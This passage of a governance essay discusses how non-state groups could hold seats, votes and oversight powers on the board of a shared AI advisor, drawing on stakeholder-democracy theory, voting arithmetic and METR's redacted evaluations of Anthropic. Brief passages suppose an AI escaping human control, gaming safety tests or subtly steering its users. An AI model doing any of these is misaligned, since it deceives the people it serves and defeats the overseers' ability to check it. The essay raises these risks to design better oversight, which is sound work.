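Terry Macdonald's *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008) proposes institutions as well as tests. In *We the stakeholders*, a review of the book, Brandi (2009) explains that Macdonald counts power as public whenever it restricts a group's autonomy in problematic ways, whoever holds it. She holds that everyone it restricts in this way is a stakeholder and should have democratic control over it. An NGO is therefore also answerable to anyone whose autonomy its work restricts in this way.

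Macdonald doesn't think this control requires elections. Macdonald and Macdonald make the same argument in an article on labour standards in the garment industry, where global elections are impractical but other mechanisms might do the same job. The book divides authorisation and accountability into four such mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it means | The farmers' NGO |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Stakeholders set the representative's tasks | The farmers can't safely give instructions |
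| Empowerment | The representative gets the means to carry them out | Donors provide money, and the board would provide the seat |
| Transparency | Stakeholders can see what the representative does | Radio might reach some farmers, but the board may keep its discussions secret |
| Disempowerment | Stakeholders can reduce or end the representative's power | Only the donors or the board could do this |

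The NGO has a weak claim to speak for the farmers, but Macdonald's premises still support the farmers' own claim to a say. They could lose their land because of the board's answer, so the board has public power over them and owes them a say whatever their government thinks. But it is hard to find anyone who can exercise that say for them.

Macdonald wants stakeholder representatives to reach decisions by discussion. If their interests are too far apart, government representatives would decide by vote. Brandi points out that a significant part of the model then reverts to representation by states. If the NGO and the plantation companies couldn't agree, the farmers' case would go to the governments, and the farmers would depend on other governments to outvote the farmers' own ministry.

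### Donors and rich countries

Donors decide which NGOs survive, and they may want different things from the people an NGO speaks for. Macdonald suggests that states have a similar problem. Brandi doubts this, because a corporate donor in an industrialised country and an Indigenous community in a very poor one are further apart, in distance and in interests, than the corresponding groups within a state. NGOs can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to what the people they serve want. For example, the closure of NGOs in the financial crisis of the late 2000s did not show that those people wanted them gone.

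Macdonald suggests that donors in the same field or region could share a system for finding and consulting stakeholders, since each donor would struggle to do it alone. Brandi questions whether this would work. An advisor's board could also pay its non-state members, but they would then depend on the institution they were there to challenge. Montanaro instead argues that people who recognise NGOs as representatives can hold them to duties towards those the NGOs speak for, whereas an NGO that is only a private organisation answers to its members and donors.

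Organisations from rich countries have a further advantage. An election gives everyone one vote, at least in principle, but Brandi sees no equivalent when representatives emerge through consultation, because educated and well-funded people are better at making themselves heard. Companies are even better at this. Sechooler (2009) warns that including non-state groups in international decisions risks increasing corporate dominance, and that the NGOs that might balance the companies often have democratic deficits of their own.

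Reserved seats are a partial remedy. The Global Fund has a separate seat for NGOs from developing countries, so a large charity in Geneva can't take it. But the rule doesn't control who funds an organisation, and an NGO in Nairobi may depend on the same few foundations as one in New York.

### People with two representatives

If Norway's elected government belonged to the board, it would already represent Norwegian farmers. If a farmers' organisation also had a seat, Norwegian farmers would be represented twice, while farmers in a non-member country might have at most a share in the organisation's seat. Saward addresses this kind of problem in *Unorthodox Representation and Democratic Equality*, which asks how unelected representatives can be compatible with equality between citizens.

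Part of the case for unelected representatives is that an election reveals little about what voters think on any one subject. Montanaro notes that critics of elections call the vote a blunt instrument, because a voter chooses a whole platform at once. A Norwegian who votes on taxes and hospitals has told the government nothing about which questions an AI system should refuse. The farmers' organisation might add something the minister doesn't know.

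That would justify listening to the organisation more clearly than giving it a vote. Montanaro warns that unelected speakers can undermine equality if they represent people whom existing institutions already serve well. A board could reserve its non-state seats for people whose governments ignore them, but somebody would have to decide which governments do so, and few members would agree to join a board that judged them this way. Seats for people who share a condition, such as the Global Fund's communities seat, avoid that judgement, but they give a second representative to some people whose governments already represent them well, such as some Norwegians.

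### Nobody can vote them out

Unelected speakers are hard to remove. Montanaro replies that they usually have less power than legislators, because they rely on publicity and persuasion and can't coerce anyone, so people can hold them to account in looser ways. Critics can expose them, members can leave and decision-makers can stop inviting them.

This is a good defence of Oxfam as a campaigner. It is a much weaker defence of an NGO with a voting seat, because the NGO's vote might decide whether the ministry gets its answer, and the farmers would have to live with the result. An organisation that asks for a vote should therefore accept stricter rules than one that asks only to be heard.

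Other members of the same constituency can sometimes remove a representative. The worker delegates who re-elected Aliaksandr Yarashuk while he was in a Belarusian prison could have voted him out instead, but few of them were Belarusian. When the people concerned can't speak freely, their peers abroad have to guess what they want.

### Choosing people by lot

Random selection avoids many of these problems. In a citizens' assembly, or mini-public, organisers draw ordinary people by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. Shoemaker (2024), in *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People*, prefers representative mini-publics even to elected politicians, arguing that politicians who stand in for citizens become their political superiors.

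Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, applies the idea to AI in a plan with three stages:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, which could produce a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies consider the main issues, and a global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the text.

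The plan has small precedents. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from roughly 1,000 Americans, and in some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard version. Landemore expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that ignore it face consequences. The plan addresses what AI is for rather than who sits on a board, but a board could use the same method to fill some of its seats.

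When a fair lottery chooses the members of an assembly, donors can't buy a seat and nobody has to join an organisation to be eligible. A roadside fruit seller who isn't counted in union membership figures has the same chance of being chosen as a union leader. Norwegians aren't counted twice within the assembly, and because members serve only briefly, being able to remove them matters less.

However, a random draw can easily miss small groups. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the world's 8.3 billion, the chance of including even one of the two million farmers would be about one in five. For a board of 20, it would be about one in 200. The organisers could hold a separate draw among the farmers, but they would need a list of them, and the ministry probably has the only one.

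The ministry would also learn which farmers the organisers had drawn. It could coach them or threaten their families, and those who felt safe enough to accept would tend to be government supporters. A farmer who criticised the plantations and was arrested after going home would have no organisation abroad to publicise the arrest. Landemore doesn't discuss repressive governments. Consulting people through chatbots would spare them the journey, but the police can search a phone, and Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access.

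Organisers could hold the draw among farmers who have recently fled the country. Refugees may be more hostile to the government than the neighbours who stayed, so they couldn't vote on the neighbours' behalf. They could still tell the board whether the NGO's description of the farmers is accurate. In a dictatorship, checking the NGO's description seems a better use of random selection than filling a seat.

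### Tests for a seat-holder

While the dictatorship lasts, nobody can show that the farmers accept them as a representative, and that includes the government. The NGO therefore has a stronger case for a right to present evidence, and to ask the board to wait, than for a vote in the farmers' name. A board could put these tests to any group that wants a vote:

- It says exactly whom it speaks for and how it knows what they want.
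- Those people choose it and can contest what it says. If that would endanger them, someone independent checks its account with people who have left, and nobody treats silence as agreement.
- It publishes its sources of money, and no single donor could close it down.
- It brings in people or information that the existing seats miss, and the poorer members of the group have a real part in choosing who speaks.
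- It can show what its earlier work changed, including for people who lost by it.
- Its term is fixed, and its constituency can remove it sooner without needing permission from a donor or a government.

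## How would non-state seats work on an AI advisor's board?

A group that can show whom it represents still needs a role on the board. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project gives non-state groups no vote, but several proposals for other AI institutions give them roles ranging from commenting on a draft report to sharing in a binding veto. None of these proposals has a track record, so any conclusions drawn from them about an advisor's board are inferences.

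### Four designs, from footnotes to vetoes

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) gives non-state groups the weakest role. Independent experts would write the panel's yearly report, and a council of 40 governments would approve it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. Two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society, would meet at least three times a year and comment on the draft. Each could add a footnote to the report only if all its members agreed, whereas any one of the 40 governments could add a dissenting footnote.

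Because the civil society council's footnote requires unanimity, a single member close to a government could block it. The proposal describes the range of companies that should sit on the industry council, but gives much less detail about who would sit on the civil society one. A campaigner with the right expertise might have more influence by sitting on the expert committee, which would exclude people with ties to industry or government but not people from civil society.

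Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) starts from China's 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation and argues that governments should run it under a treaty. A civil society advisory council would give affected communities, technology developers and member states an equal voice. The article adapts this from the International Labour Organization (ILO), where it says governments, employers and workers have one vote each. Governments actually hold half the ILO's votes, so they would have less weight on the new council than at the ILO. But the council would only advise, and the article doesn't say how governments would have to respond or who would choose the communities' speakers. It also proposes a jointly run pool of computing power, the part of the plan most like a shared advisor, but doesn't say who would vote on its use.

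Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give non-state groups full membership. States, companies, researchers and civil society would be equally represented in a body that licenses the software connections through which people use powerful models. The body could cut off users who broke the rules. States could veto the founding standards but not technical enforcement. The public could comment on important decisions, and the groups involved could appeal them.

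Bayer doesn't specify the number of seats or the voting rule, and the meaning of "equal" depends on both. If each of the four groups had a quarter of the votes and a simple majority decided, the other three groups could together outvote all the world's governments. The organisation would leave out divisive subjects such as privacy and bias so that more countries would join. A government's request for a list of likely strike organisers might therefore fall outside the organisation's mandate.

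Only one of these designs includes a binding veto, and it is for a university. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose committees that can stop the military from using AI research. Their model committee has three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer, all with equal votes. Five of the eight must agree to a veto. Representatives of outside communities can start a case, and the committee then has 30 days to decide. It publishes its decisions and reconsiders each veto every year, and researchers can appeal.

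The two community members need three allies to block anything. This is surprising, because Sahoo and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that affected communities should control such bodies. They suggest that the committee's members could be elected by research communities or appointed through a transparent process, but neither method lets the affected communities choose the members.

The default matters too. A use goes ahead unless five members object, so four who don't object can let it through. If the committee instead needed five votes to approve a use, four members could block it, and the community members would need only two allies. An advisor's board would have to choose between these defaults for every new kind of question.

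Non-state groups could also start an institution themselves. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) propose that charitable foundations do this without waiting for governments. They estimate that private American foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That much money could pay for the experts and intergovernmental meetings they propose, but probably not for building and running a superhuman AI system. Groups that want a say over a shared advisor will therefore most likely have to get it from the governments that fund the advisor.

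### Votes that never count: the Forethought shares

Adding non-state seats to an existing plan may change nothing. In Forethought's plan, the founders hold 67% of the shares, which would meet the two-thirds rule for major decisions even if non-state groups held all of the remaining 33%.

If the founders gave non-state groups 10% of the votes out of the 23% that the plan puts on sale, other countries would hold the remaining 13% plus the 10% reserved for countries in good standing, or 23% in total. The table's figures are for a case in which everyone votes, those reserved shares carry votes, and the eight smaller founders divide their 15% equally.

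| Smaller founders voting no | Founders' votes in favour | Can united non-state groups help to block? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | No |
| One | 65.1% | Only if other countries cast about 21.5 of their 23 points against |
| Two | 63.3% | Only if other countries cast about 19.6 points against |
| Three | 61.4% | Only if other countries cast about 17.7 points against |
| Four or more | 59.5% or less | They aren't needed, because the plan also requires six of the nine founders to agree |

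Non-state groups, with a tenth of the votes, could decide a major question only if one, two or three founders dissented and most other countries sided with those founders. Their votes would never change the result on an ordinary question, because the United States alone has 52%.

Counting non-state members' votes separately would help them much more than giving them more votes. The International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, has a council that counts votes this way, according to Forethought's overview of international organisations. Important decisions need two-thirds of the votes overall and a majority in each of several chambers of countries with similar interests. If six non-state members formed such a chamber on an advisor's board, any three could block a major decision, however little equity they had.

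Governments would probably resist such a chamber. The United States has not joined the Seabed Authority, which does not weight votes by size or contribution. A country that could build the advisor alone would have even less reason to accept a chamber of trade unions and patient groups.

### A board of 12 governments and 6 others

Equal votes give non-state members a better chance. On a board with 12 governments and 6 non-state members, each with one vote, a simple majority is 10 votes and a two-thirds majority is 12 if everyone votes.

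| Governments voting no | Governments voting yes | Non-state votes needed for a simple majority | Non-state votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | The motion can't pass |

On a board with 12 government members and six non-state members, a simple majority rule lets governments pass a decision without any non-state votes unless at least three governments dissent. Under a two-thirds rule, they need a non-state vote as soon as one government dissents. The six seats therefore give non-state groups far more influence under the two-thirds rule.

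This strength depends on the six non-state members voting together. If they do, they need one government's vote to block a motion under the two-thirds rule. If two of them represent AI companies and vote with the governments that support the motion, the other four need three governments' votes to block it.

Absences can also weaken the non-state members' influence. If the board counts only members who are present, and two non-state members can't get visas, 16 people vote and the threshold falls to 11. The governments can then pass a motion without any non-state votes, even if one government doesn't support it. An advisor's board could avoid this by requiring two-thirds of all seats, or by letting members vote remotely.

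A high threshold also makes it harder to stop what the advisor is already doing. If switching the advisor off took 12 votes, seven governments could keep it running against everyone else's wishes. The board could instead require 12 votes to allow a new use but only seven to pause one. The six non-state members and one government could then stop a use they thought dangerous. The pause could end after a fixed time unless a majority extended it, so that those seven couldn't stop the use forever.

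### Where the older organisations are a poor guide

Both examples assume that suitable people fill the six seats. ILO delegates come from existing unions and employers' federations, and the Global Fund could draw on organised groups of people with HIV. People affected by an AI's advice have no such organisation, and some may not know that the advisor was involved.

The board could fill its non-state seats from patients' associations, unions and farmers' organisations, without needing groups defined by the AI. These organisations already know what harm looks like in their own fields. One model is a seat tied to a condition, like the Global Fund's communities seat. But a patients' association can't spot a harmful answer about a drug if it doesn't know that anyone asked, so its seat would be of little use without some access to the record of questions.

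Some people would still have no one to represent them, because they have nothing in common except that the same piece of advice hurt them. The board could appoint a public advocate to look for such cases. The advocate would have a weaker claim to represent people than a patients' association would, so the right to raise cases seems more appropriate than a vote.

Speed is another problem. The ILO waited two and a half years for a court's opinion on the right to strike, and even the 30 days that Sahoo and colleagues allow could be too long for an advisor's board. Bayer's emergency bodies could meet within hours, which is too soon for a representative who has to consult unions in 50 countries. These bodies would take advice from national authorities and scientists, but Bayer doesn't mention civil society there.

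Most decisions, however, can be made before an emergency. The full board could take its time deciding which kinds of question the advisor refuses. A small committee with a non-state member on call could handle exceptions, and its decisions could lapse unless the full board confirmed them. The committee could be allowed to refuse or pause an answer but not to release one, since nobody can take an answer back. This limit could do harm in an epidemic, when the urgent decision might be to release an answer.

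It is also unclear whether a union official or a nurse could check the work of a superhuman system, since even specialists struggle to assess such a system's safety. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. AI companies publish test results, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

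Being unable to check the AI's answers is a poor reason to exclude only non-state members, because a foreign minister couldn't check them either. Much of the board's work would also concern how people use an answer. A union official can see the danger in a list of likely strike organisers without knowing whether it is accurate.

This reply is less convincing when the board has to decide whether the advisor itself is safe. If the advisor were subtly steering its users, every board member would depend on technical staff to notice. Governments can ask their ministries and national laboratories, but non-state members would need a budget to hire their own experts. Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public, because people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't examine. If that evidence were public, outside scientists could also help the members who have no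 laboratory.

AI companies may also claim the place that employers have at the ILO. Völkerrechtsblog already gives technology developers an equal voice on its advisory council. But ILO employers bargain with workers because each side needs something from the other, and an AI company needs little from the patients or farmers affected by the advisor's answers. A company with a vote could also help decide on its own contract, since under Forethought's plan the project hires one or more AI companies to build its models.

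The companies' best argument for a seat is that they know more than anyone else about what the systems can do. Morse and colleagues think industry experts might share that knowledge more readily if they met the panel regularly. Their knowledge is a good reason to listen to companies, but they don't need a vote to explain how a model works. If governments insisted on giving them one, the board could count it with the votes of the members who pay, as the Global Fund does.

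### Six outsiders inside Anthropic

Secrecy is a harder problem than any of these. A union can't hold its representative to account for a vote if the representative isn't allowed to say what the vote was about. Governments would have some good reasons for secrecy, since the advisor's answer about a weakness in a power grid could help an attacker.

One way to handle secrecy is to let outsiders see confidential material but limit what they publish. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, began doing this in October 2026 with staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

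Syzov (2026) reports in *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access*, a Ukrainian news report, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers about these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

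The first large test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

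METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment. That is much broader than the categories in the October terms. A separate agreement may have covered the work, but the difference shows why outsiders on an advisor's board would need the exact limits in writing before they started.

An earlier review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their whole text but removed nothing. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team saw far more. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because reviewers who see more secrets have more to leave out.

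METR's access let it disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In September, after Anthropic promised the access but before it announced the details, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The later agreement gave METR more freedom to publish, but Anthropic still runs the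 offices and the computers.

A treaty could give non-state members of an advisor's board firmer rights than METR has, so that no single member could end their access. It could also have a neutral official settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic, the company under review, decides what to redact, and governments on a board would be tempted to do the same, citing national security.

If each government ran the security checks on non-state members from its own country, Belarus could have kept Aliaksandr Yarashuk off the board by refusing him clearance. The board would have to run the checks itself and apply the same rules to governments' delegates.

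None of this fully solves the accountability problem. METR can tell readers that it has left out information and how much its conclusion depends on that information. Similarly, a workers' representative could report voting against a request involving workplace surveillance without naming the government that made it. The union's members would know less than usual about a vote cast in their name, but enough to ask questions.

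METR's researchers also differ from non-state representatives because they are there for their expertise and don't speak for any group. Their work shows that outsiders can examine secrets and still publish criticism, but it doesn't show that a representative under the same limits could keep the trust of millions of workers or patients.

### Powers that don't need a majority

METR has influenced the public debate about Anthropic without voting on the company's decisions. Non-state members of an advisor's board could have similar influence, with or without votes.

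One right is to **ask questions**. Each non-state member could put a fixed number to the advisor every year, under the same refusal policy as governments. The limit would keep non-state members from using too much of the system's time. A union could ask which chemical in a factory is making its members ill. As with direct applications to the Global Fund, this right shouldn't depend on winning a majority.

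Members could also **see which questions the advisor refused**. If it refused a request for a list of strike organisers, a workers' representative could watch for the same request reworded to seem harmless. Governments would object that their questions would reveal their plans. The board could show only the subject and the reason for the refusal, but then the workers' representative wouldn't know which unions to warn. A record of the questions the advisor answered would probably be even more useful, because those answers can hurt people.

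A power to **delay a use** of the advisor would give members time to consult the people affected. The effect of a delay would vary greatly with the subject. If a finance ministry wants to know how a currency will move next week, a 30-day delay amounts to a refusal. For a plan to clear farmland, 30 days might be just long enough to identify the people who live there. If the question concerns a new medicine, people could die during the delay. Each question could therefore be delayed only once, and two-thirds of the board could end the delay early.

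The right to **order an audit** could work like the ILO's special meetings, which 12 worker members can force. On the invented board, any four of the six non-state members might be allowed to send in auditors. They should also choose the auditors, because a host government would prefer people it already knew. METR's experience suggests that the board would have to agree in advance on what the auditors could see and publish.

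Finally, a member who loses a vote could **publish a dissent**. The unanimity rule that Morse and colleagues propose would silence a minority within a minority, so each board member should have this right individually. If secret evidence was decisive, the member could say so without describing it, as METR does. People outside the board would then have some basis for judging their representative's vote.

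These powers would suit a group like the farmers' NGO, because nobody can confirm that it represents the people it claims to represent. Governments might also accept these powers more readily than extra votes, because governments would still make the final decision.

But whoever can change the board's rules can also take these powers away. On the invented board, 12 governments voting together could abolish them even if rule changes required a two-thirds majority. To prevent this, the founding treaty would have to require most non-state members to agree before anyone could remove their powers.
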